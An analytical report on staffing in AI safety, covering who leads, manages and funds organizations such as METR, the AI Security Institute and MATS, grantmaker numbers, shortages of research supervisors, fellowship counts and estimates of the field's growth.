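AI practitioners in general are much older than either group of researchers, with an average age of 41. Even so, they had worked in AI for a median of only five years. The average was nine because a few had worked in the field for decades. Many of those in their late thirties or forties must therefore have started out in another field. A new technical field does not have to be staffed mostly by people in their twenties, although research, unlike the wider industry, seems to attract them.

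## Who leads, manages and funds the work in AI safety organizations

Surveys and training records mostly describe people who do research or are preparing to. Fewer people run organizations, manage staff or give out money, and the best evidence on them is the biographies that they or their employers have published. These biographies list jobs rather than ages, so they show leaders' experience better than their age.

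### Leaders of four organizations

The table below covers an evaluator of AI models, a government institute, a training program and a company safety team. The career details come from the METR staff pages *Beth Barnes* and *Chris Painter*, the British government biographies *Henry De Zoete* and *Nate Burnikell*, and what Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution about MATS and Anthropic. The sample is very small and not random, and it leaves out university centers, which professors usually run.

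| Organization | Started | Leader | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022 | Beth Barnes, chief executive | Research at DeepMind and OpenAI |
| METR | 2022 | Chris Painter, president | AI fellowship at the US Defense Department; machine learning for medicine and biotechnology |
| AI Security Institute | 2023 | Henry de Zoete, director | Technology startup founder; adviser on AI to the British prime minister |
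| AI Security Institute | 2023 | Nate Burnikell, chief strategy officer | Civil service, then the institute's own research unit |
| MATS | 2021 | Ryan Kidd, co-executive director | Participant in the MATS pilot |
| Anthropic's alignment science team | 2021 (company) | Jan Leike, co-lead | Head of a safety team at OpenAI |

None of these organizations existed before 2021, so nobody has led one for much more than five years. Their leaders differ mainly in how much management experience they brought from elsewhere.

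Barnes started METR as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Before that, Barnes had worked on forecasting the progress of AI models at DeepMind and tested safety techniques at OpenAI. Barnes's biography mentions no earlier management job, so METR may well be the first organization Barnes has run. According to METR's *Emma Abele*, Abele had a background in fluid mechanics and joined METR as chief of staff in March 2023, then gradually took over much of the work of growing and managing the team. By early 2025 Abele was executive director.

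Kidd credits Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang with founding MATS. Zhang soon left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, and Warlop left shortly afterwards. Kidd and a new colleague took over, and a couple of years later they turned the program into a separate nonprofit because it had outgrown the organization that handled its money.

Leike led safety research at OpenAI as head of its Superalignment team before joining Anthropic, and is an experienced leader by the field's standards. But OpenAI lost a research leader when Anthropic hired Leike, and hiring between companies does not increase the number of research leaders in the field.

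The British institute has drawn its directors from government instead. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, had worked on Brexit, on Covid strategy and in the prime minister's private office, according to the government biography *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* dates Beaumont's first government role to 2007. De Zoete took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Burnikell, promoted at the same time, had worked on the government's Covid response and on housing Ukrainian refugees before joining the task force that became the institute.

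None of these four appears to have worked in AI safety before 2023, but all had management experience. A government can staff a new institute from its large civil service, where managing people and budgets is a common career. A nonprofit like METR has no such pool of managers to draw on, which may be why it promoted a chief of staff with a background in fluid mechanics to executive director within about two years.

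The institute has also had leaders with long experience in the field. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer from October 2023, had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked there from 2017 to 2020, and then led governance work at OpenAI, as BusinessCloud reported. By 2026 Leung had worked on AI policy for about nine years, which puts Leung among the few hundred people already in the field before its recent growth. Leung stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

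Professors are the clearest exceptions in a field led mostly by young people. Stuart Russell had taught at Berkeley for about thirty years before setting up the Center for Human-Compatible AI there. Yarin Gal, a professor, has been research director at the AI Security Institute. A later research director, Chris Summerfield, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had between them led teams at Oxford, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio is on the institute's advisory board. People like these have supervised researchers for years, though much of that supervision was in other areas of AI or in other sciences.

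The institute has had to look for more such people. Its careers page now lists both Gal and Irving as former leaders. In June 2026 it advertised for a chief research officer to run the institute jointly with the director (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). In October it used its job board to invite expressions of interest in a research director post. Neither notice proves that good candidates are scarce, because any organization has to replace people who leave, and employers sometimes invite expressions of interest without an urgent vacancy.

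### Up to 18 people per manager

Managers below the top leaders at the big companies may each oversee many people. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 direct reports. Kidd believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Kidd works at neither company, was speaking from memory, and was giving examples of large teams rather than averages.

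A research manager with eighteen people would spend nine hours a week just on a half-hour meeting with each of them, before reading a draft or looking at a failed experiment. Kidd thought such flat teams made employers choosy, because each new hire adds to a manager's load unless that person can soon manage others. Kidd thought this was why many people retrain for AI safety and still can't get hired.

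A shortage of managers is one plausible cause, especially in fast-growing teams. Kidd said that the alignment science team was tripling every year, while FAR AI, a research nonprofit, and MATS were doubling. A team that triples needs three times as many managers to keep the same number of people under each. If none of the original managers leave, two thirds of the managers at the end of the year will be new to the post.

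Flat structures, in which each manager has many people, make it easier to fill management posts from within. Suppose a manager has six people and the company triples the number of teams, keeping them the same size and promoting from within. Two of the original six must become managers, or one in three. If the manager had started with 18 people, two of the 18 would have to be promoted, or one in nine. A company that doubts whether a third of its researchers could manage others might therefore choose large teams, even though each researcher would get less attention.

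But teams can be large for reasons other than scarcity. A company might hire researchers who need little supervision, which would make 18 reports easier to manage. Teams can also become temporarily large when promotions lag behind fast hiring. And a researcher's formal manager may not be the person who guides their experiments. Kidd described a model at Google that separates research managers from people managers, and said that MATS tries to divide the work between mentors and research managers in a similar way. Under such a system, a people manager with 18 reports could leave most of the scientific supervision to others.

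The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if companies published how long their management vacancies stay open. If companies have large teams mainly by choice, they should have few such vacancies and fill them quickly. The numbers fit employers' reports of a shortage of research supervisors, but on their own they are weak evidence of one.

### Grantmakers

Grantmakers investigate projects and recommend which ones philanthropists should fund. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety.

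Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team at Coefficient Giving and posts online as lukeprog, expected the organization to direct about $1 billion to AI projects in 2026 from its main backer alone (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Divided among all the AI safety grantmakers in the world, that would be $17 million to $33 million each. Muehlhauser thought a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

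Muehlhauser's colleagues judge proposals and renew grants, but increasingly they also look for gaps in the field, outline an organization that could fill one, and recruit someone to start it. A grantmaker in a first or second job can therefore have a large say in who leads a new organization.

Career advice has tended to present grantmaking as work for experienced people. 80,000 Hours, as quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggested that someone might work in technical AI safety, rise into management at an AI company and only then move into grantmaking. Its newer guide, *Grantmaking for AI safety*, says that experience as an investor, manager or recruiter helps but that people enter the field by many paths.

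Coefficient Giving often hires people much earlier in their careers. Muehlhauser wrote that general grantmaking jobs often suit people who have just finished a first degree or are in or just out of graduate school, and named four team members who had joined at that stage. According to Muehlhauser, all four directed large sums and helped with strategy within 18 months. More specialized jobs, such as those for experts on China or information security, require several years of work experience.

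Hazell was one of the four. According to Coefficient Giving's *Julian Hazell*, Hazell joined in August 2023 after a summer fellowship and a research assistant's job at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and some work for a charity that encourages giving. By the spring of 2026 Hazell was head of AI strategy at another funder, the Astralis Foundation. Jake Mendel had instead been a researcher at Apollo Research, studying the inner workings of AI models. Mendel joined in November 2024 and was a program associate according to Open Philanthropy's *Jake Mendel*, and a senior program officer according to Coefficient Giving's more recent *Jake Mendel*.

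Even fellows can do some of this work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers fellows junior grantmaking roles on a team that gave more than $150 million in 2025. They help lead grant investigations and work on plans for new organizations.

These careers show that Coefficient Giving trusts some people with little experience, but they don't show how well early-career grantmakers do in general. Muehlhauser was judging his own team's hires, and he named only ones who had worked out. Jenna Parr, a reader who commented on the post, pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Their careers are therefore a poor guide to a typical graduate's prospects.

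Hazell and Muehlhauser both denied that a grantmaker needs about six years of work experience. The blogger Scott Alexander had gathered from Hazell that this was required, which would explain why many bright young people applied but few were hired. But Hazell added that senior people were much scarcer, and Muehlhauser said the team could take on only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers for them. So even if being young doesn't rule applicants out, a shortage of senior colleagues can limit how many young people are hired.

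#### The case for hiring them young

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports how a grantmaker in AI governance explained why so few colleagues had much professional experience. The grantmaker mainly pointed to the drawbacks of hiring experienced people. A senior person in AI safety is usually already doing something valuable, and moving that person into grantmaking leaves a gap that may be hard to fill. Experienced people from outside the field don't always work out, partly because some lack commitment to its goals, whereas a young recruit who cares about those goals has time to learn.

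The grantmaker also doubted that experience teaches much in policy work. Someone can campaign for a law for years without learning whether their efforts made a difference or whether the law reduced the danger from AI. Experienced advocates often disagree strongly about what has helped. If they haven't learned which tactics work, a funder loses little by hiring someone inexperienced.

Critics reply that people who have never done advocacy are badly placed to judge it, and they have a point. An experienced lobbyist may not know whether an AI bill will prevent a disaster, but does find out whether legislators return calls, whether an amendment survives and which allies keep their promises. That knowledge helps a funder tell a realistic campaign plan from a hopeless one. A grantmaker who has only done research may also find research proposals easier to judge, and so favor them unintentionally.

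The argument about taking senior people away from other work is stronger, but only for people who already hold senior jobs in AI safety. It doesn't apply to someone who has spent fifteen years in a legislature or a consumer campaign and would otherwise do no AI safety work. According to the review, the grantmaker who made these arguments also started in the job early in their career, so they were partly defending their own career path.

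Coefficient Giving also seems to place some value on experience. In a 2026 advertisement for grantmakers, copied on the job site Jobera, it said its AI governance and policy team was particularly interested in people who had worked in government, at a think tank or on policy at an AI company. The team was still open to talented generalists, but wanted at least one person to specialize in American policy.

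#### Whether there are too few

Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, doubted that the field needs more grantmakers of any age. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full time in AI safety and about 50 made grants, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If the average organization has ten staff, each grantmaker would cover about three organizations. Many of those workers also need no grants because they work at companies or in government.

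A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 workers was probably too low, and 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand supports this. At 3,000 to 4,000, there would be 60 to 80 workers per grantmaker. The grantmaker also objected to focusing on the ratio, because much of the job is to bring in people who aren't yet in the field. Abramovitch was not persuaded by this, and suggested that if good projects were scarcer than money, some grantmakers should go and run projects themselves.

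The number of grantmakers needed depends partly on how thoroughly they investigate. Alexander has sometimes worked for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to look into applicants and give away millions of dollars. Muehlhauser replied that this fund mostly responds to applications, while finding a founder for a new organization takes far more time and knowledge of the field. In June, Hazell added that AI safety funders seemed to be investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier, which would let the same number of people handle more grants.

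Funders can also grow only so fast. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year and that Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled. At least six of Longview's ten grantmakers were therefore in their first year on the team. The review speculates that faster growth might lower the quality of the work, though neither funder had said so.

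### Heads of operations

Organizations also need someone to run hiring, finances, offices and internal systems. One generalist may do all of this in a nonprofit of eight people, but a nonprofit of 40 needs a team and someone to lead it, with a title such as head of operations or chief of staff.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes these leaders as particularly scarce, based on unpublished data and interviews, including five that its author conducted with senior operations professionals. A vacancy can hold back the rest of an organization. A good head of operations may let it hire several more researchers by organizing recruitment, paying the new staff and keeping track of decisions as the team grows.

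According to anecdotes in the review, openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Senior candidates are hard to find partly because employers want both experience and commitment to the field's goals. Young candidates have trouble getting started because most fellowships select for research skills. Most organizers of university AI safety groups, though they seem like natural recruits, want to be researchers, who tend to be better paid.

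The review says that hardly any group outside AI safety has experience of building a field, apart from organizers in effective altruism. One commenter found this astonishing, since the environmental movement has been recruiting and organizing people for well over a century, and labor, religious and health movements also have long experience of it. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they share no professional network and their job titles rarely mention field-building. A determined employer could reduce this difficulty by approaching those movements directly.

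People describe the shortage with more confidence than the evidence supports. The data are unpublished, so outsiders can't check how many senior posts were empty or for how long. Abele's rise at METR shows that an organization can sometimes train its own leader, but this takes time and requires a suitable junior person and someone able to teach them.

### Founders and chief executives

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence of a shortage of people to start and run organizations. Its author suspected that one existed and had heard of a few organizations that struggled for a long time to hire a leader, but knew of no incubator (a program that helps founders get started) that had reported a lack of promising candidates. The author could only guess that the number of new AI safety organizations each year was in the low tens.

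Funders are more certain that the field lacks founders. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a Coefficient Giving appeal, says that no significant project is working on most of the activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI models from theft. Kidd, too, told The Cognitive Revolution that the field strongly needs founders.

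A lack of applications is weak evidence of a lack of able people, since someone who could start a security company may never have heard that a philanthropist would pay for it. Muehlhauser's experience supports this. He also calls founders a bottleneck, but says that grantmakers can find more by searching longer. He says much of the team's success has come from finding people outside its immediate network, who then built large new organizations with its grants.

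Founding an organization is fairly common in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites MATS's figure that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have done so. Mentors thought 16% of fellows in one cohort were capable of it, which is not much higher, so a good share of those who could found an organization may already be doing so. Some chief executives were therefore fellows only a few years ago, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who went through MATS before leading Apollo Research.

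Founders usually come from research because research is how people in AI safety earn the trust of funders and incubators. The review's author believed that a large share of the field's nonprofit leaders are or used to be researchers, but had not counted them. Barnes is one example. Choosing good experiments is poor preparation for setting a budget or dismissing someone, and a researcher who founds a nonprofit becomes its chief executive immediately, even without having managed anyone. Counting leaders by title, as AE Studio's survey did, therefore overstates how many people have long leadership experience.

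Pay and status may also discourage people from leading AI safety organizations. In most professions, someone who takes charge of an organization gains both. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that in AI safety a technical researcher can have as much of both without taking on the risk that the organization will fail. If a chief executive leaves and nobody suitable applies, one of the researchers may take the job out of duty, and it will look to outsiders as if the post was easy to fill.

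## What hiring managers say about the shortage of senior researchers

In 2024, MATS staff examined the common claim in AI safety that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck. They interviewed 31 senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and others for 30 minutes to two hours each, and promised them anonymity. They concluded that the claim was only partly right. It mostly held for mid-sized organizations that wanted more leadership capacity, and even those often needed people skills more than original insight. Small organizations usually formed around a founder's ideas or found senior advisers early.

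Teichman's 23 follow-up interviews for MATS in late 2025 led to a stronger conclusion, that a shortage of people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organizations. The two findings are compatible, because an organization can have plenty of research ideas and still lack anyone with time to guide the people who would test them.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In its 2024 study, MATS sorted researchers into three types by what they do best. Connectors turn their original ideas about the dangers of AI into research programs that experiments can inform. One of MATS's examples was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one, as Ethan Perez does at Anthropic. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the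 work to others. MATS counted its own staff among them.

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the big AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 full-time staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 full-time staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

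Each type gains seniority differently. Iterators can be useful almost immediately on someone else's project, and they develop research taste by running many experiments, although MATS warned that some may never lead a team. Most have already proved themselves in another field, often as engineers. Amplifiers learn much of their job in ordinary workplaces. Connectors contribute little at first because they get better at reasoning about AI safety mainly through long practice, preferably with experts, who have little time to spare. An AI safety organization could therefore recruit a 45-year-old amplifier from another industry, but it would find hardly any experienced connectors there.

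Few organizations wanted another connector in 2024. One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organizations would need. The low demand is therefore poor evidence that the field has enough people who can set a research direction. It mainly shows that founders who have already set a direction want help pursuing it.

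The ranking can also hide how much managers matter. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, commented that the team considered managers its most important hires and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. One of the study's co-authors replied that a single manager allows a team to add five to ten more iterators. Many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them," plus one or two connectors. So an employer may want five times as many iterators as managers but be unable to hire the iterators until it finds the managers.

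### How the shortage could sustain itself

In Teichman's account, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. An organization that hires juniors faster than it adds supervisors overloads its supervisors, even if it has the money for more salaries. Organizations therefore wait for people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers. Promising newcomers who aren't hired have trouble getting the experience they need to work independently and eventually supervise others.

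Suppose a nonprofit has four senior researchers, who can each guide up to three juniors, and already employs 12 juniors. A donor offers to pay for six more people. If all six are juniors, each senior researcher will have to guide four or five. If two of the six are senior, the nonprofit can take on the four juniors and still have room for two more. So it makes sense for the nonprofit to reject a good junior candidate and keep looking for a senior one. But if every employer does this, few juniors will become senior, and the next round of hiring will be just as hard.

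The MATS mentors of winter 2023–24 gave some direct support for the start of this chain. For 95% of them, supervising one more fellow would have taken time away from their own projects. This doesn't show how many juniors a mentor can take before the juniors suffer.

Fellowships help somewhat by giving newcomers a few months of supervised work without requiring an employer to commit to them, but that is a short time in which to become senior. In 2024 MATS wrote that the necessary skills usually take years to develop. Its main research phase then lasted ten weeks, so it preferred applicants who were "90 percent of the way there." Some employers told Teichman that three-month projects were often too short even to tell whether a fellow could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

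### Whom MATS asked

MATS chose the organizations for both studies' interviews from its own knowledge of the field, and it has a stake in the findings. It trains junior researchers, draws its mentors from some of the field's main employers and depends on donations. Teichman thanks three funders in the report and invites readers to give. The finding that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring is convenient for MATS, which runs one. The finding that supervisors are in short supply deserves more trust because it is less convenient for MATS, since it implies that the field will struggle to employ the people MATS trains.

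Asking only employers and funders may introduce a different bias. A hiring manager who has rejected 200 applicants will find it easier to believe that the field lacks independent researchers than that the selection process missed several. Interviews with rejected applicants, or with juniors who did well after another organization turned them down, could have tested this.

Teichman also reported impressions rather than counts, so "a major bottleneck" could sum up the views of eight interviewees or of twenty. Without numbers, readers can't tell whether the shortage worsened between the two studies or the second study covered it in more detail. Teichman conducted and analyzed all 23 interviews alone, which made the questions more consistent but left the interpretation to one person.

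There is much less evidence on governance. MATS left governance organizations out of its 2024 analysis because it doubted that it had enough data on them, and Teichman interviewed fewer people from governance than from technical research. The governance interviewees described a different main gap. Many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. An internship in a congressional office might help with that more than a senior AI safety researcher could.

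Other employers' answers partly support the MATS account. Hiring managers told BlueDot Impact that they needed people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Their organizations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of big technology companies, which further limits which experienced people they can hire. BlueDot Impact also has an interest here, since it recommends its own course to people who want to enter the field.

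In a larger survey, however, leaders of AI safety organizations did not list senior researchers among the candidates they found hardest to hire. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) summarizes what 38 leaders told 80,000 Hours. They had the most trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Several leaders thought that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship to get hired.

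Those leaders made an exception for technical research, which is mostly what Teichman's account covers. Conor Barnes was also writing a newsletter for job hunters, who can more easily act on a demand for Mandarin speakers than on one for research directors. Still, a summary of 38 leaders' answers would probably have included a lack of senior researchers if it were the main problem across the whole field. The shortage probably matters much more in technical research than in policy or operations.

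### More than 2,000 fellows a year

The number of newcomers is easier to estimate than the number of supervisors. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which run programs for people entering AI safety, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships across about 20 programs that year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the same range, but its author wrote it at about the same time and thanked several people who run such programs, so the two estimates may have a common source.

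This count includes some people more than once. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, including MATS and ERA. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 80 (about 12%) had done one beforehand. If the same share of the 2026 fellows have been fellows before, the number of new people is closer to 1,750 to 2,200.

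MATS had about three fellows per mentor in the winter of 2023–24. At that ratio, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need roughly 670 to 830 mentor slots in a year. Hilton's rough estimate for the whole field at the start of 2023 was 400 full-time equivalents. Some mentors take several groups a year, and part-time programs need less of their time. Even so, many mentors probably joined the field quite recently.

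Repeat fellowships might mean that fellows can't find jobs, and Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows went on to another one. But a reader replied that some people may need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers, rather than three. Many of the moves between programs in Clay's data also look like ordinary progress. Thirteen people had moved between MATS and SPAR, a part-time program that people often do first, and seven between MATS and the ARENA bootcamp. Fellows were more likely to do another fellowship after ERA (20%) than after MATS (7%), which suggests that some use ERA as a step toward more competitive programs.

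The real share of repeat fellows is probably above 21.5%. Clay could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those people may well have left out less prestigious fellowships. Current participants have also not had time to do another. Nobody knows how many fellows repeated because they had failed to find work.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, the same share that Kidd gives for MATS. Clay made the estimate quickly and without a formal definition of AI safety work, and people who have left the field may be less likely to list an old fellowship. But if the figure is even roughly right, most of the rejection happens when people apply to fellowships, so there could be a severe bottleneck even though most fellows apparently find work in the field. Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent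 Constraints in AI Safety*.

### Headcount limits, hiring bars and other routes

Teichman found that at some larger, well-established organizations, internal headcount limits, rather than a lack of supervisors, stopped teams from growing even when they clearly had the capacity. An extra senior researcher would not help these teams grow. Teichman treated these organizations as exceptions, but large employers have many jobs, so a hiring limit at two of them could keep out more people than a lack of supervisors at ten small nonprofits.

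Some people in the field think there are too few employers for the number of able applicants. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written when MATS was still called SERI MATS, an employer in the middle of a hiring round estimated that many more candidates met a reasonable bar than it could hire. The piece suggests that the applicants to that one round could have staffed a handful of new organizations. That surplus would support Teichman's account if the new organizations lacked someone to lead them, but would count against it if capable leaders were available and couldn't get funding.

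Employers may also set the bar in the wrong place. Teichman attributes high bars to the risk that a bad hire will use up supervision an organization can't spare, so caution is reasonable. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, despite their very low acceptance rates. A lack of capacity can't explain the empty places, so either the remaining applicants were too weak or the selectors failed to recognize good ones. Staff who read thousands of applications can't spend long on each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

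Some of Teichman's interviewees seem to suspect that they are overlooking good candidates. They suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship does, though the candidates would finish less research. They also wanted mentors to rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence on a standard form. These changes would help employers find juniors who need less supervision than their applications suggest, but they would not increase the number of supervisors.

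Career advisers have argued that the bottleneck affects people who enter through fellowships much more than those who come from a doctorate or a software job. Professors supervise doctoral students as part of their job, and technology companies train junior engineers because they need the staff. These people therefore get most of their training before they apply to an AI safety organization, without taking up a senior AI safety researcher's time.

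Hiring experienced people from outside the field works better for some jobs than for others. A senior software engineer is well prepared for product jobs at AI companies. MATS estimated in 2024 that experienced iterators from outside may need six months or more to learn what AI safety research requires. It thought connectors were nearly impossible to recruit from outside. Other fields can therefore supply many of the people who need little supervision, but fewer of those who can give newcomers a research direction.

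Kairos and Constellation disagree more fundamentally. They argue that the scarcest people are generalists, such as program managers, recruiters and founders, and that an additional researcher now does less good than before, especially outside the top 10%. In their experience, a research opening attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while an opening for other work often attracts five or fewer. They based their argument on about 30 conversations with senior leaders over six months and on their own hiring. They were announcing a new program to train generalists, so they had as much reason to stress the shortage of generalists as MATS has to stress the importance of fellowships.

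The disagreement is partly about terminology. Kairos and Constellation count people managers as generalists, whereas MATS would call many of them amplifiers. Both sides agree that organizations need more people who can manage. But if dozens of applicants for a research job are qualified, the employer should be able to find one who needs little supervision, unless "qualified" means only that they could do the work with guidance.

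### Whether research managers relieve the shortage

If supervision takes too much of senior researchers' time, organizations can give part of it to someone else. At MATS, research managers guide and coordinate the fellows and introduce them to other researchers, while mentors concentrate on the science.

MATS introduced these managers in the winter of 2023–24 and later asked mentors and fellows how much the managers had helped. The median mentor and the median fellow both reported accomplishing 10% more because of them. The median mentor reported gaining four productive hours, and the median fellow ten. Mentors valued the support at $3,000 and fellows at $1,000.

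A 10% gain would increase the supply of supervision only slightly. If ten mentors who each had three fellows used the whole gain for mentoring, they could take on three more fellows in total. Four hours over a ten-week research phase is also less than half an hour a week. MATS relied on participants' own estimates and had no comparison group without research managers. However, this was the first cohort with research managers, who may have become more useful with practice.

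A manager who takes over more of the job could have a larger effect. The co-author who replied to the Anthropic researcher in 2024 estimated that a manager accounts for about half of a team's output. On a team of five to ten people, a manager would then be worth two and a half to five of them, if the organization couldn't have hired those people otherwise. This is a rough guess about full-time managers at research organizations, so it doesn't contradict the mentors' much smaller estimate for part of a manager's time during a fellowship.

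Research managers are also in short supply. 80,000 Hours calls research management a substantial bottleneck because the job requires some familiarity with AI safety research as well as management experience and strong interpersonal skills. People who know the research usually want to do it themselves. In 2024, MATS found that too few amplifiers were arriving from other fields, and too few technical staff were moving into management, to meet demand. About 18 months later, Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting amplifiers was an easy gain for the field.

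Managers are common in the wider economy, and MATS thought in 2024 that organizations often hired amplifiers successfully even if the hires knew little about AI safety. So the number of suitable people depends on how much an employer requires them to know about the research. Interviewees at growing organizations also told MATS that people with a strong research vision tend to be worse at the compromise the job requires. They preferred good managers with some knowledge of AI safety to people with strong opinions about it.

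A few fellowships have also found managers by offering jobs of about three months to researchers who are between positions. This gives early-career researchers some experience of supervising, which they would otherwise get only after an employer had made them senior. But it takes time away from their own research, and a good publication may help them more in getting a research job.

### AI tools and junior work

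Teichman's interviewees expected AI to make the shortage worse. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were starting to use AI agents that could build entire software features. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed when the AI had designed a program badly and told it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite.

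The same reasoning applies to experiments. If an AI agent can run in an afternoon what used to take a junior researcher two weeks, a team can test many more ideas, so choosing the right ones and noticing flawed results matter more. Choosing well requires research taste. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. MATS reports that most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of iterators' daily work.

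In the short run this could worsen the shortage of senior researchers. Employers would have fewer tasks simple enough to give beginners, who have traditionally developed judgment by doing such tasks. A senior researcher with several AI agents might also prefer them to a junior colleague who needs an hour of advice a week.

But AI could also speed up training. A newcomer who can direct a group of agents can choose experiments and check results in the first month, instead of spending a year carrying out someone else's plan. Agents could answer many of the questions that now interrupt a supervisor. Newcomers would learn faster this way only if they found out when they had chosen badly, and many may still need an experienced person to tell them.

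Employers' forecasts have also been unstable. In 2024, MATS's interviewees disagreed about what the field would need, and few wanted connectors. Teichman later told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 study had held up, but that the three types still seemed sound. Teichman added that the companies still wanted iterators, but ideally ones with exceptional research taste, because they expected AI to replace much of what iterators do.

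Job advertisements offer a partial check on these expectations. On June 17, 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight AI safety organizations. Only about four (6%) were open to early-career people, meaning that the title indicated a junior job or the advertisement asked for two years of experience or less. Another 46% had a senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four.

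These numbers fit what employers told Teichman, but the definitions are loose. A chief of staff is senior but not a researcher, and MATS's October advertisement for a research manager, which asked for two to five years of experience, would have counted as open to early-career people. About half of the 69 jobs fit neither group, based on their titles or requirements. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that the count understates how hard it is to get in, because organizations fill many senior jobs without advertising them. But they also hire juniors directly from fellowships, and the count would miss those jobs too.

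Anthropic's job board had almost the same share of early-career openings, though most of its jobs have nothing to do with safety. AIS Hiring Snapshot takes this as a sign that the pattern extends across the field. The low share is consistent with AI tools reducing demand for juniors at the companies that use them most, but a company short of managers would also advertise few junior jobs. A single count can't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether Anthropic had more junior openings before its engineers began working with agents.

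## How far growth alone explains short experience

Growth alone may explain some of the shortage that employers describe. If a field doubles in size in three years, at least half of the people in it have less than three years' experience in the field, however well it trains them. How much this explains depends on how fast AI safety has grown and how many people leave it.

### Estimates of the field's size

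The 2025 count of 1,100 that 80,000 Hours thought too low is also the most detailed recent one. It included 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its compiler used an AI search tool to look for organizations, then estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and research output. The compiler described the final number for each as an intuitive guess.

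Readers who knew the organizations found both undercounts and overcounts in the list. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed. Someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. One organization appeared twice, and many Chinese groups were missing.

The same compiler had estimated 400 people in 2022, so the rise to 1,100 three years later works out to growth of 40% a year. But the 2025 list included organizations that the earlier one had missed, so some of that growth comes from better counting. A curve fitted to the 2025 list alone suggested that technical staff had grown by only 21% a year since 2010.

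The curve errs in the opposite direction, making the early field look too big and its later growth too slow. It used each organization's current staff count for every year since the organization opened, so Google DeepMind counted as 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. One person who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research, while the curve implied about 50. If there were 30 in 2015 and 600 in 2025, the number of technical researchers grew by about 35% a year.

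80,000 Hours' figures give another estimate of the field's growth. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* gives a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000 for Hilton's figure of 400 people in January 2023. 80,000 Hours also thought, with little confidence, that around 800 more people worked in complementary roles. If its "few thousand" for February 2026 means 3,000 to 4,000 people and includes those roles, the field grew by 35% to 48% a year. If it excludes them, the field roughly doubled every year.

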